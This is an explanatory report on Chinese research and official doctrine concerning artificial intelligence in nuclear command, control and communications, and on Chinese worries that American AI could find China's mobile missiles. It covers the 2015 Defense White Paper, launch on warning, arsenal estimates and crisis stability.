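# Chinese research on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

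## How does a state command its nuclear weapons, and how does China do it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers, procedures and links through which a nuclear-armed state's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. Since at least the late 2010s, researchers at Chinese military institutes and universities have studied how artificial intelligence could take over or speed up tasks such as spotting missile launches, merging intelligence reports, keeping radio links open under jamming and laying out options for a commander. The systems themselves are secret. A paper in a Chinese engineering journal shows that researchers considered a problem worth studying, but it is weak evidence of what the armed forces have installed.

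China is unusual because so much of its system is new. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, pointed out that the United States has to modernise ageing equipment, whereas China was still building some parts for the first time, especially those that detect an incoming attack. She thought that China, with fewer old systems to work around, might be more willing to adopt new technology, partly to make up for military weaknesses elsewhere.

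### Authority and machinery

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes a nuclear launch as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems, though people tend to picture it as a single choice by a head of state. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also distinguishes two terms that other writers treat as one. In American doctrine, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, while NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and staff used to exercise it.

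The same doctrine divides NC2 into five functions: maintaining the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out or to stop. Even if a state promises that a human will make the decision, software could still shape the plans and the information about events on which that human relies. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and an uncounted number of ordinary military networks feed into them. China publishes no comparable figure.

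### One alert, from sensor to launch

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a long-range missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later, once it climbs above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. Since the Cold War, conventional software has filtered out noise, joined separate detections into a track and calculated where the missile will land. AI could help with cases that fixed rules handle badly, such as telling a launch from a fire or a glint of sunlight, or following a warhead that changes course.

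Officers at a warning centre then judge whether the tracks are real, how many there are, who sent them and where they are heading. They check satellite data against radar data, and both against slower intelligence, such as reports of submarines that left port the week before. Computers already do some of this data fusion (combining several reports into one estimate), and AI could do more of it faster. The assessment can produce a false positive (an alarm when there is no attack) or a false negative (a missed attack). Kania found that Chinese strategists were deeply concerned about missed attacks. They seemed less worried about false alarms than the American and Russian militaries, which have more historical experience of them.

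Next the leaders decide. They have minutes if they want to fire before the incoming warheads land, but they may have days or weeks if they are prepared to absorb the attack first. Software already stores prepared plans and displays the state of the forces. AI could also propose or compare responses, which is what "decision support" means. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine, which stress and lack of time make worse. A leader might not know that AI had shaped the briefing, because the AI could be part of an intelligence system several steps removed from the nuclear chain.

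The order then has to reach the launch crews in a form they can recognise as genuine. Software already handles encryption and authentication. AI could find a working route when an enemy has jammed or destroyed some of the links. There is a partial Soviet precedent, though accounts vary. According to Kania, the Soviet Union explored a fully automatic counterstrike system, the "Dead Hand", and appears to have deployed a system called Perimetr, which kept a human in the loop and used some kind of AI, mainly for communications.

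Finally, the crews check the order and fire. Guidance computers have steered missiles for decades. AI could recognise a target in flight, control a manoeuvring weapon, and predict which launcher parts will fail so that technicians can replace them first.

In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter adjacent systems.

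### The kinds of AI involved

"Artificial intelligence" covers several techniques in this literature, and they suit different stages. In pattern recognition, a program learns from many labelled examples, such as images with and without a missile launcher, to label new ones. Prediction uses past data to estimate something not yet observed, such as a missile's path over the next minute or when a pump will break. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score it receives. This suits problems like choosing radio frequencies against a jammer or playing a war game. Language models learn from large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions or draft plans. All four depend on their training data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war. A program that recommends nuclear responses would therefore have to learn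 from simulations and exercises, which reflect their designers' assumptions. Far more real data is available for recognising patterns in satellite images.

### China's chain of command

The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is at the top of the country's nuclear command. Xi Jinping is its chairman and the Party's general secretary. Kania inferred from how the system works that in all likelihood only Xi, in those roles, could authorise a nuclear attack, but Beijing has not published the rule. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles, answers directly to the CMC and not to the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a conventional war.

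The fullest open account of the chain of command is a March 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Air Force. According to the summary in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), command decisions come from the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. Theatre and service command posts are in hardened underground sites, on road vehicles or in aircraft. In a nuclear campaign, orders "would most likely flow from the CMC directly to the nuclear launch units", skipping the joint campaign headquarters to save time, though this direct line is the analysts' reconstruction.

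On the same account, joint theatre command posts collect, analyse and pass on data from warning sensors. Warning information may therefore travel through headquarters that the launch order bypasses. An error made at a theatre post could reach Beijing in the warning data, even though theatre commanders have no authority over nuclear weapons. Saalman expects that AI would help the Rocket Force sift large amounts of data and communicate the results quickly. She infers this from the structure of the command system and does not report that any such AI is in use.

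The Rocket Force has its own communications for nuclear units, which Kania describes as combining radio, fibre-optic cable and satellites. Its conventional units also use a shared PLA command platform to coordinate with other services. As of 2019, no nuclear unit was known to use that platform, though Kania saw signs that some of the underlying systems depended on one another.

China has traditionally kept its warheads in central storage, apart from the missiles, which physically guards against unauthorised or accidental launch. A submarine on nuclear patrol, however, has to carry its warheads, and radio reaches it under water only with difficulty, at very low frequencies. Kania thought this might raise questions about delegating authority, though she considered delegation relatively unlikely. She found no definitive evidence that China uses permissive action links, the coded locks that stop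 a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command.

Two later changes have dated these descriptions. In April 2024, a month after the China Aerospace Studies Institute published its report, Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had run the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015. Three forces that answer to the CMC replaced it: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which manages networks. Earlier diagrams that show the Strategic Support Force supplying satellite data or communications are therefore out of date.

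The other change is in the top military leadership. On 28 August 2026 China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state CMC, the commission's government counterpart, after investigations into suspected violations of discipline and law. Zhang had been second-in-command and Liu chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department. Reuters' *China removes two top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left two active members, including Xi, on a body that once had seven. The remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo in October, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). He also helps to oversee discipline within the military. Nothing public shows that the launch procedure has changed. But if an alert came today, Xi would formally have only one officer to consult, unless he called in people from outside the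 commission.

### No first use, second strike and launch on warning

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* explains that this pledge commits Beijing to use them only in response to a nuclear attack by another country. China also says it will not use or threaten to use them against countries without nuclear weapons. India is the only other country with a no-first-use policy, and it attaches conditions.

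A state that has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first needs confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. It can hide its missiles by moving them around on lorries or submarines, protect them in concrete, or own so many that some are bound to survive. Chinese planners long relied on a small force that was hard to find, which was enough for what outside scholars call "assured retaliation".

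Launch on warning is a different answer to the same problem. A state fires back after detecting the attack but before the warheads land, so that the enemy's missiles hit empty silos. Some authoritative Chinese texts imply that this is compatible with no first use. According to Kania, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treats a faster counterattack as consistent with the pledge. The reasoning is that the enemy has already struck first by launching. A 2015 textbook from the PLA's National Defence University called for missile units to be on high alert at all times.

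The argument holds only if the warning is correct. A country that launches on a false alarm has used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed. Waiting for explosions avoids this mistake, though the country may lose much of its force. A shift to launch on warning therefore means relying far more on sensors and on the people and software that interpret their data. Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that we can learn more about the change in Chinese doctrine from the sensors and the command chain than from the number of warheads. This claim has some merit, but good warning has other uses, such as getting leaders into shelters and mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

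### A growing arsenal and two explanations

China does not publish the size of its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at 620 warheads in June 2026, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). A month later, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600. The two estimates are not independent, since Kristensen has long contributed to SIPRI's count as well. The total was about 290 in 2019, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), and the US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

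China's nuclear force has land, sea and air legs. On land, China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields since 2020, and it has deployed new road-mobile missiles. At sea, it has nuclear-powered submarines. On 6 July 2026, one of them fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 being tested at full range for the first time. The JL-2 could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the continental United States. The Pentagon estimates that the longer-range JL-3 has replaced the JL-2 on deployed submarines. The air leg is the least developed and consists of the H-6N bomber, with the H-20 to follow.

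Many in Washington see this growth as a break with minimum deterrence, which *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, quoting a standard definition, describes as threatening just enough damage to prevent an attack, with as few weapons as possible. The alternative, limited deterrence, requires enough weapons to fight at every level of a nuclear war and deny the enemy victory. Some US officials and analysts believe that China wants parity with the United States, a means of coercing its neighbours, or a force for limited nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked more cautiously whether China still holds to its traditional goal of nuclear stability, given the expansion and Chinese interest in launching under attack.

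Zhang interprets the same facts as an old strategy applied to a new adversary. In this account, China's leaders have always based the size of the nuclear force on the threat from the country they feared most. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could hit Soviet cities it stopped building missiles and producing fissile material, even though it had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, then a near-ally. After 2011 the United States became the country they feared most, and during the military reforms of 2015–16 they decided how large the new force should be. They worried most that American missile defences and counterforce weapons (those meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces) could leave China unable to strike back. In China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), the defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi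 gave the official position that China keeps its capabilities at the minimum required for national security and does not take part in any arms race.

The halt in the 1980s is good evidence for Zhang's reading, because a government that wanted warheads for their own sake would have kept going. But that was four decades ago, and a sufficient force was easier to build against the Soviet Union than against an adversary that keeps improving its defences. Zhang concludes that how far the buildup goes will depend heavily on what the United States builds. A "minimum" defined that way has no fixed ceiling, so passing 1,000 warheads would not prove either side right. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, attributes the relationship more to widening perception gaps than to deliberate design, which would help explain how each government can sincerely regard its own forces as defensive.

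Both explanations have similar implications for the command system. A silo cannot move, and an adversary with good satellites will know where it is. Several hundred new silos therefore give Chinese leaders a stronger reason to want reliable warning within minutes and a fast, secure line to the crews. The US Defense Department believes that China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability.

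## What did the 2015 Defense White Paper ask for, and how does AI research follow from it?

About five years before China began building its new silo fields, its government said publicly that it wanted better warning and faster command for its nuclear forces. It said so in *China's Military Strategy*, usually called the 2015 Defense White Paper, which the State Council Information Office published on 26 May 2015. The paper is a general statement of military policy, covering subjects from border patrols to disaster relief, and one paragraph deals with building up the nuclear force. Kania quotes from that paragraph in her survey of new technology in Chinese nuclear command. The white paper's text gives only weak support for the idea that the researchers she goes on to describe were carrying out the government's requests.

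### One sentence on nuclear forces

Most of the paragraph restates the no-first-use pledge and China's other long-standing promises. A later sentence says China would "optimize its nuclear force structure" and work on "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid reaction, and survivability and protection". The stated purpose was to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China.

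The drafters defined none of these terms. Missile penetration means getting warheads past an opponent's missile defences, and survivability and protection mean keeping enough of the force intact through an attack. Rapid reaction is vaguer. The 2015 National Defence University textbook that called for keeping missile units always on high alert defined it, according to Kania, as the speed with which missile forces carry out combat operations. Its editors thought this speed depended on reconnaissance, the commander's judgement of what the enemy was doing, alert levels, training and NC3. On that definition the terms overlap considerably, and better software at a warning centre would help with at least three of them.

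In the White Paper, the government also told the Second Artillery Force, as the Rocket Force was called until the end of 2015, to informatize, to make its missiles safer and more reliable, and to strengthen both nuclear counterattack and precision strikes. The force was to keep "an appropriate level of vigilance in peacetime", although according to the next sentence it was to maintain "all time vigilance". The government also gave the air force the tasks of strategic early warning and missile defence.

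Two days after the White Paper was published, Zhao (2015) argued in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* that its early-warning clause was more important than its renewed no-first-use pledge. White papers had mentioned "rapid response" since 2004, but China had never before said that it wanted strategic early warning for its nuclear forces.

Zhao thought the wording was ambiguous. It could mean satellites and radars like the American network, which would make launch on warning possible. It could mean warning for a missile defence system, since China had already tested interceptors. Or it could mean the older practice of watching an adversary mobilise for war, in which case China had not yet committed to building the satellites and long-range radars. Zhao was wary of launch on warning, which would leave leaders about 15 minutes at most to decide. They might not know whether the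 incoming missiles were nuclear, or whether the target was the nuclear force or something next to it.

The three readings call for different software. A launch-detection network needs programs that can follow a fast object within minutes, whereas a watch on mobilisation needs programs that sift reports and images over weeks. A Chinese paper on AI for "early warning" might therefore be relevant to the clause under one reading but not another. In 2018, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation showed a missile-warning system at the Zhuhai air show. The company said, in a description Kania quotes, that the system would support both "strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations". This is some evidence for Zhao's first two readings, but it comes from a sales display with little technical detail.

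### Smart weapons and informatized war

The 2015 Defense White Paper does not mention artificial intelligence, in connection with nuclear forces or anything else. The closest passage, on world trends, describes "long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned weapons" as increasingly sophisticated. The paper lists this among the changes that posed "new and severe challenges to China's military security". The passage describes a threat and does not call for Chinese laboratories to build such weapons.

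The word "smart" in the 2015 white paper's list of trends probably translates *zhinenghua*, the term the PLA later used for its whole effort to modernise with AI. Kania gives almost the same list, with *zhinenghua* in place of "smart", and translates it as "intelligentized". Her list draws on a December 2016 article in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, by a former political commissar of a missile brigade.

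The government asked for informatization, or "informationization" in the official English. In 1993 the guideline for the armed forces was to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. A 2004 revision changed this to local wars "under conditions of informationization", and in 2015 it became "informationized local wars". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, explained that these are regional conflicts in which command, communications, intelligence and surveillance play major roles (FPRI, 2015). The white paper therefore calls for the armed forces to use information systems to join separate units and weapons into a single force.

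Informatization means getting data to the people and machines that need it, and intelligentization means having software learn from that data or act on it. Intelligentization depends on informatization because a program cannot merge radar and satellite reports, for example, unless both reach the same computer. Some of the groundwork for AI in nuclear command is therefore part of informatization, the older concept, and the 2015 White Paper clearly supports that groundwork.

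The 2015 white paper does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence in either direction. Zhao recalled that the 2013 white paper had left out the no-first-use pledge, which worried some foreign analysts. Chinese experts replied that the document was about another subject, and the pledge was back in 2015. Similarly, according to SIPRI, the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review referred directly to AI only in a brief remark about a planned Russian underwater drone, even though the United States led the world in military AI at the time.

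### Matching the aims to the research

Some Chinese authors argue that AI could improve nuclear command. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports a view among Chinese strategists that AI can speed up NC3's reactions, improve situational awareness and make the system more resilient. The same strategists also see serious risks. Saalman's 2026 survey describes a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, who thought that AI could make early warning more reliable and improve NC3's performance. It also describes a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University suggested that a state could protect its retaliatory forces with deception and with adversarial networks, programs that can generate misleading data to fool another AI.

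These authors connect a technology with a capability, but they don't say that the 2015 white paper prompted the work. Jiang discusses the white paper from November 2025. Kania is the one who discusses the 2015 sentence and the technical research together. The Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, says that as China develops its warning systems towards launch on warning, Beijing has more reason to let AI process the data.

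In the table below, "Chinese author" means someone in China has argued that the technology would serve the capability, whether or not that person mentioned the white paper. "Only plausible" means the connection makes technical sense but is not attributed to any named author.

| Aim in the 2015 text | Research said to serve it | Who draws the link |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic early warning | Data fusion and detection of missile launches | Chinese author (Zhang Dongdong, reported by Saalman); outside analysts (Kania, Jamestown Foundation) |
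| Command and control | Decision support | Outside analyst (Kania); a Chinese author (Jiang) links AI to NC3 more generally |
| Missile penetration | Guidance that lets a hypersonic glide vehicle evade interceptors | Outside analyst (Saalman) |
| Missile penetration | Target recognition | Only plausible |
| Rapid reaction | Faster data fusion and decision support | Chinese author (Jiang, on reaction speed); outside analyst (Kania) |
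| Survivability and protection | Deception against an enemy's reconnaissance | Chinese authors (Chen and Zhu, reported by Saalman) |
| Survivability and protection | Anti-jamming for communications | Only plausible; Jiang mentions resilience but not jamming |

The early-warning row has the best support. Kania thought China's weakness in early warning appeared to be motivating the use of AI, and a Chinese author independently makes the technical case for using it there.

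Target recognition fits the white paper's nuclear requirements least well, because a missile aimed at a fixed point does not need to recognise a ship or a lorry, and recognising one does little to get a warhead past an interceptor. It better matches the white paper's separate instruction to the Second Artillery to improve its medium- and long-range precision strikes. Anti-jamming is a more reasonable match for the nuclear requirements, because a force that survives an attack is useless if it cannot receive orders. However, Kania's discussion of secure nuclear communications is mostly about quantum encryption and barely covers AI.

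### Did the white paper set the research in motion?

Some of the work predates the 2015 white paper. Kania traces "command automation", the PLA's programme of computer networks for passing on orders and merging intelligence, back to the 1990s. In 2010 Yang Guopeng finished a doctoral thesis at the PLA Information Engineering University on using machine learning to classify hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. In 2014 the Politburo invited Xiao Tianliang, who edited the 2015 textbook that defined rapid response, to present at a study session on new trends in military technology.

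Saalman reports that in 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, started developing deep-learning target recognition and sensors that combine data from several radars. The work could have started a few months after the white paper, but a company would normally have planned and budgeted for it before the paper came out.

Most of the technical papers that Kania cites are from after 2015, including a 2016 article on recognising targets in radar images, a 2017 article on mission planning and a 2018 article on decision support with deep learning. This timing fits the idea that the white paper started the work, but Chinese military engineers would probably have taken up deep learning anyway, because it was spreading through image recognition worldwide in those years.

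Saalman (2018), in *Fear of False Negatives*, made a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings and found mostly methodical work on how AI and autonomy could improve existing platforms. Some of the writings came from an academy for armoured forces and a naval aviation institute, so part of the sample probably had no nuclear purpose. The work looks much more like engineers trying a new method on familiar equipment than like a programme organised around five nuclear aims. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, wrote that national AI strategies had appeared relatively late and that the technology was already outpacing them. She also saw fear of falling behind as a motive across East Asia. That fear gives Chinese researchers, who follow American projects closely, another reason to work on military AI.

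A citation of the white paper in a technical article would not prove much either. Chinese military writers often present their work as a response to instructions from above. In January 2016 the Rocket Force's commander, Wei Fenghe, and a co-author published an article on modernising the force whose title, in Kania's translation, begins "Keeping in mind the words and listening to the party's command". That August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department called for intelligentized command decision-making in an article framed as a study of Xi's "important sayings". An engineer who opens an article by quoting the white paper may be following the same convention, or may be justifying the project to a funder.

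White papers are also an unusual way to give orders, because they are public. The Jamestown Foundation warned that they would generally disappoint anyone hoping for a description of China's latest weapons or details of its force structure. China Daily (2015) carried the nuclear paragraph on a bilingual page on the day of release, which suggests that foreigners were part of the intended audience. Military laboratories are more likely to take their tasks from classified plans, funding guides and contracts. The white paper and the research may both reflect decisions set out in those documents, so they could resemble each other without one having caused the other.

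A call for proposals that repeated the white paper's early-warning clause and offered money for AI work on it would be stronger evidence that the paper directed research. A Rocket Force contract for missile-warning software signed after May 2015 would also help, as would a rise in Chinese papers on missile warning that clearly outpaced the growth of Chinese AI research in general. Neither Kania nor Saalman reports anything like this for nuclear command. The closest case is a November 2020 contract in which the Strategic Support Force reportedly ordered an AI-based early-warning platform, but it was meant to detect cyberattacks. The white paper is good evidence of what China's leaders wanted for their nuclear forces, but much poorer evidence of why any particular laboratory took up AI.

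### The same aims in later documents

After 2015, official texts rarely linked AI to nuclear weapons. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is the main national AI strategy. Its only nuclear reference, according to Saalman, is to AI platforms for security at nuclear power plants. A companion plan for 2018–2020 does not mention nuclear applications. In his report to the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, Xi called for faster "military intelligentization", which made it a priority for the whole PLA.

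The next defence white paper, in July 2019, listed AI among the technologies entering military use and described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. This was a clear change from the 2015 paper, which had used "smart" as one adjective among several. The 2019 paper gave no detail on nuclear forces beyond noting that the Rocket Force had commissioned the DF-26 missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*.

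The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* returned to the nuclear aims. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as prerequisites and says very little about false alarms. Saalman found few concrete details in it about how nuclear command is organised. The book supports the idea that the PLA wants speed, which gives AI an obvious role, but it does not show that the PLA has chosen AI to achieve it.

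*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, repeats the 2015 list almost word for word. In the 2025 version, China "is improving" its early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability, while the 2015 version used the future tense. "Protection" is missing from the English text, and "rapid reaction" has become "rapid response", which may only be a translator's choice. The government also added that command of nuclear forces is "highly centralized" and that units act strictly on the CMC's orders.

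The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* judged that this passage "speaks to but falls short of confirming" the American claim that China is preparing a form of launch on warning for its silos. That seems right, since the nearly identical sentence of 2015 could be read in several ways and the government has not ruled any out. The passage on nuclear policy does not mention AI. Elsewhere, the document lists AI among several military technologies that challenge strategic stability, and calls for governing it and keeping "relevant weapons systems" under human control.

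Calls for military AI became more urgent in 2026. In *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, Liu reported on a *PLA Daily* commentary that urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster. According to the commentary, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran was the first war in which AI was part of the entire cycle of operations.

On 30 July, Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernisation, with a lecture by Sun Zheng of the CMC's strategic planning office. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese report, published the next day, again uses *zhinenghua* for "intelligent" in that last phrase. Xi still treats networks as part of the route to AI, and "gradually" suggests the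 system is some way off. Neither report mentions nuclear forces.

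## Why do Chinese researchers fear that American AI could find and destroy China's missiles?

Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China might then have too few left to retaliate. The researchers were writing while China's leaders were calling for more military AI. On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military, by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, who also spoke to experts and former US officials.

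### From satellite pictures to a first strike

China's force has to work after an American attack, so what counts is how many warheads would still reach their targets:

warheads that arrive = warheads before the attack × share that survives × share that gets past missile defences

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 warheads on mobile missiles. If 70% survive an American attack and 80% of those get past the defences, 56 arrive. If the United States gets better at finding the missiles and only 10% survive, 8 arrive. The defences would probably also stop a larger share of the survivors, because interceptors cope better with a few warheads than with many. Eight nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any country, but a Chinese planner would not want to rely on an American president seeing it that way. This helps explain why, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives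 on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, missile defence alarms Chinese security experts more than anything else. They also believe that the United States is trying to develop ways to watch mobile missiles from space.

China cannot hide its silos, so it relies on thick concrete and large numbers to protect them. Planners commonly assume that an attacker would aim two warheads at each silo. At that rate, the United States would use 640 warheads against China's silos, which number about 320. That is more than a third of the roughly 1,800 warheads it has deployed. AI adds little to the search for silos, which are large and sit in the desert, but it might help analysts work out which ones contain missiles.

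A mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that a nearby nuclear explosion would destroy. It survives by hiding in tunnels, valleys and forests, and by moving before an attacker who has seen it can strike. The attacker has to notice the vehicle, recognise it as a launcher, keep track of it and get a weapon there in time. Satellites and drones collect far more images than human analysts can examine, so a launcher may have driven away before anyone looks at the image that shows it. Software can check each image as it arrives, compare it with older ones and match it with intercepted radio signals. It might also identify places where launchers usually go.

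In a Chinese journal article on American military AI and strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) argue that AI weakens crisis stability, which is high when neither side would gain much by striking first. In their account, AI makes American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them more effective, makes Chinese missiles easier to find, and improves American defences against any missiles that survive a first strike. They conclude that this shifts the balance towards the United States and makes it more tempted to strike first.

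Chinese researchers take much of their evidence from open American and other Western sources. They cite a 2015 article by Austin Long and Brendan Green for the claim that American stealth drones secretly drop sensors, and that software turns the data into a constantly updated picture of mobile-missile bases and patrol patterns. They also cite a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme to find hidden nuclear missiles, and researchers at the University of Missouri who trained a program to spot suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. These sources are good evidence that Americans are interested in the problem, but much weaker evidence that they have solved it. An air-defence site has a recognisable layout and usually stays where it is, while a missile on a lorry can move and hide in a tunnel.

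Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing made the same case in 2021, in a passage translated by Su and Yuan (2023) in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. They wrote that technologically advanced countries could find, identify, track and destroy mobile and hidden launchers, and that a country with this ability might hope to eliminate its opponent's nuclear force in a single blow.

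### Why doubt could be enough

The Tsinghua University scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI did not have to make a successful first strike possible. In Su and Yuan's translation, "it is enough to weaken the credibility of nuclear strikes and retaliation". Saalman dates their report to August 2018, while Su and Yuan date it to 2019.

Leaders who begin to doubt that their missiles would survive an attack have a reason to fire them early in a crisis, when they have very little time to think. Or they may build more dangerous weapons to make up for the weakness. Chen and Zhu thought that the resulting arms race would push countries into deploying unsafe AI systems, which would increase the danger further. Chinese leaders could react this way even if the United States could not find a single launcher, as long as they suspected that it could or that Washington thought it could.

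The two scholars were less gloomy about remedies, writing that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. They gave the example of a country that strengthens its silos so that it can still retaliate after a first strike. They also suggested that better reconnaissance could be stabilizing, because it would give more reliable information to governments that distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. These two ideas are in some tension, because a satellite that shows Washington that China is not preparing an attack also shows it where some of China's launchers are.

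Western researchers have made similar arguments. In April 2018 a working group convened by RAND, an American research organisation, warned that faster AI analysis of more sensor data could undermine states' confidence in their deterrents, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Chinese authors read this literature, and two PLA analysts in Su and Yuan's collection based their list of nuclear uses for AI on a 2019 article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Chinese studies are therefore not all independent assessments of American capabilities, and many probably draw on the same Western articles and news reports.

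### Where does "90 seconds" come from?

According to the Times review, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, quotes a longer version of the sentence, which attributes the time saving to AI "and other technologies". Neither Noude nor Stanciuc names the researchers or their paper, explains which stage of the process the figure covers, or gives any evidence for it.

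The starting figure roughly matches the flight time of an incoming missile, so the researchers may mean the whole period in which an American president under attack would hear the warning, consult advisers and order a response. If so, the claim is about how quickly the United States could retaliate and has little to do with finding Chinese launchers. A government planning a first strike chooses when to attack and can take days to decide.

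They could also mean the time between spotting a target and ordering an attack on it. Speed matters more there, but the weapon still takes time to arrive. If the order took 20 minutes and the missile's flight took 30, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 33 kilometres away when the warhead landed. Cutting the time for the order to 90 seconds would reduce that distance to 21 kilometres and, in open country, shrink the area where the launcher might be from about 3,500 square kilometres to about 1,400. That would help an attacker a good deal, but the launcher would still probably escape unless the attacker could follow it and correct the weapon's course in flight.

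Ding and Jiang give a similar figure. Citing a 2020 article in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, they write that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with the US military, used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use the figure to argue that commanders in a nuclear crisis would hand over part of their judgement to machines. But nothing in their description connects the work to nuclear weapons, and it sounds more like ordinary battlefield targeting. The 90-second figure may also come from a conventional experiment, though this is a guess.

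There is better evidence that American officers want to go faster. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will speed up decisions in nuclear command and control, but they insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) reports that American forces used AI to help complete a mission in just over 10 minutes during the war against Iran. That time is still several times longer than 90 seconds, and the mission was a conventional attack, which needs no presidential nuclear order.

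Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. That is a more plausible worry than a president having 90 seconds to decide. The 90-second figure comes without the reasoning behind it, so it should be treated as what two PLA researchers think is possible, not as an estimate of American performance.

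### Conventional weapons and drone swarms

An attack on China's nuclear forces could be conventional. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) wrote in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* that both China and Russia saw advanced American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to their deterrents. If conventional weapons were destroying its missiles, Beijing would have to choose between breaking its no-first-use pledge and losing its nuclear force.

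Chinese authors disagree about how much AI adds to this danger, most clearly in the case of drone swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. A July 2021 opinion article in the *PLA Daily*, summarised in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, argued that swarms could get through several layers of air defence and strike first, threatening China's ability to counterattack. Possible targets included the vehicles that carry nuclear missiles, the command system and the early-warning system.

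The *PLA Daily* article warned that an adversary could achieve "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other no matter who fired first. Zhang Dongdong, a Dalian scholar, used the same Chinese phrase in 2022. He argued that AI would greatly improve the ability to disarm a nuclear state with conventional weapons, and that some countries would want this ability even if they had no plans to use it, because it would give them leverage in negotiations.

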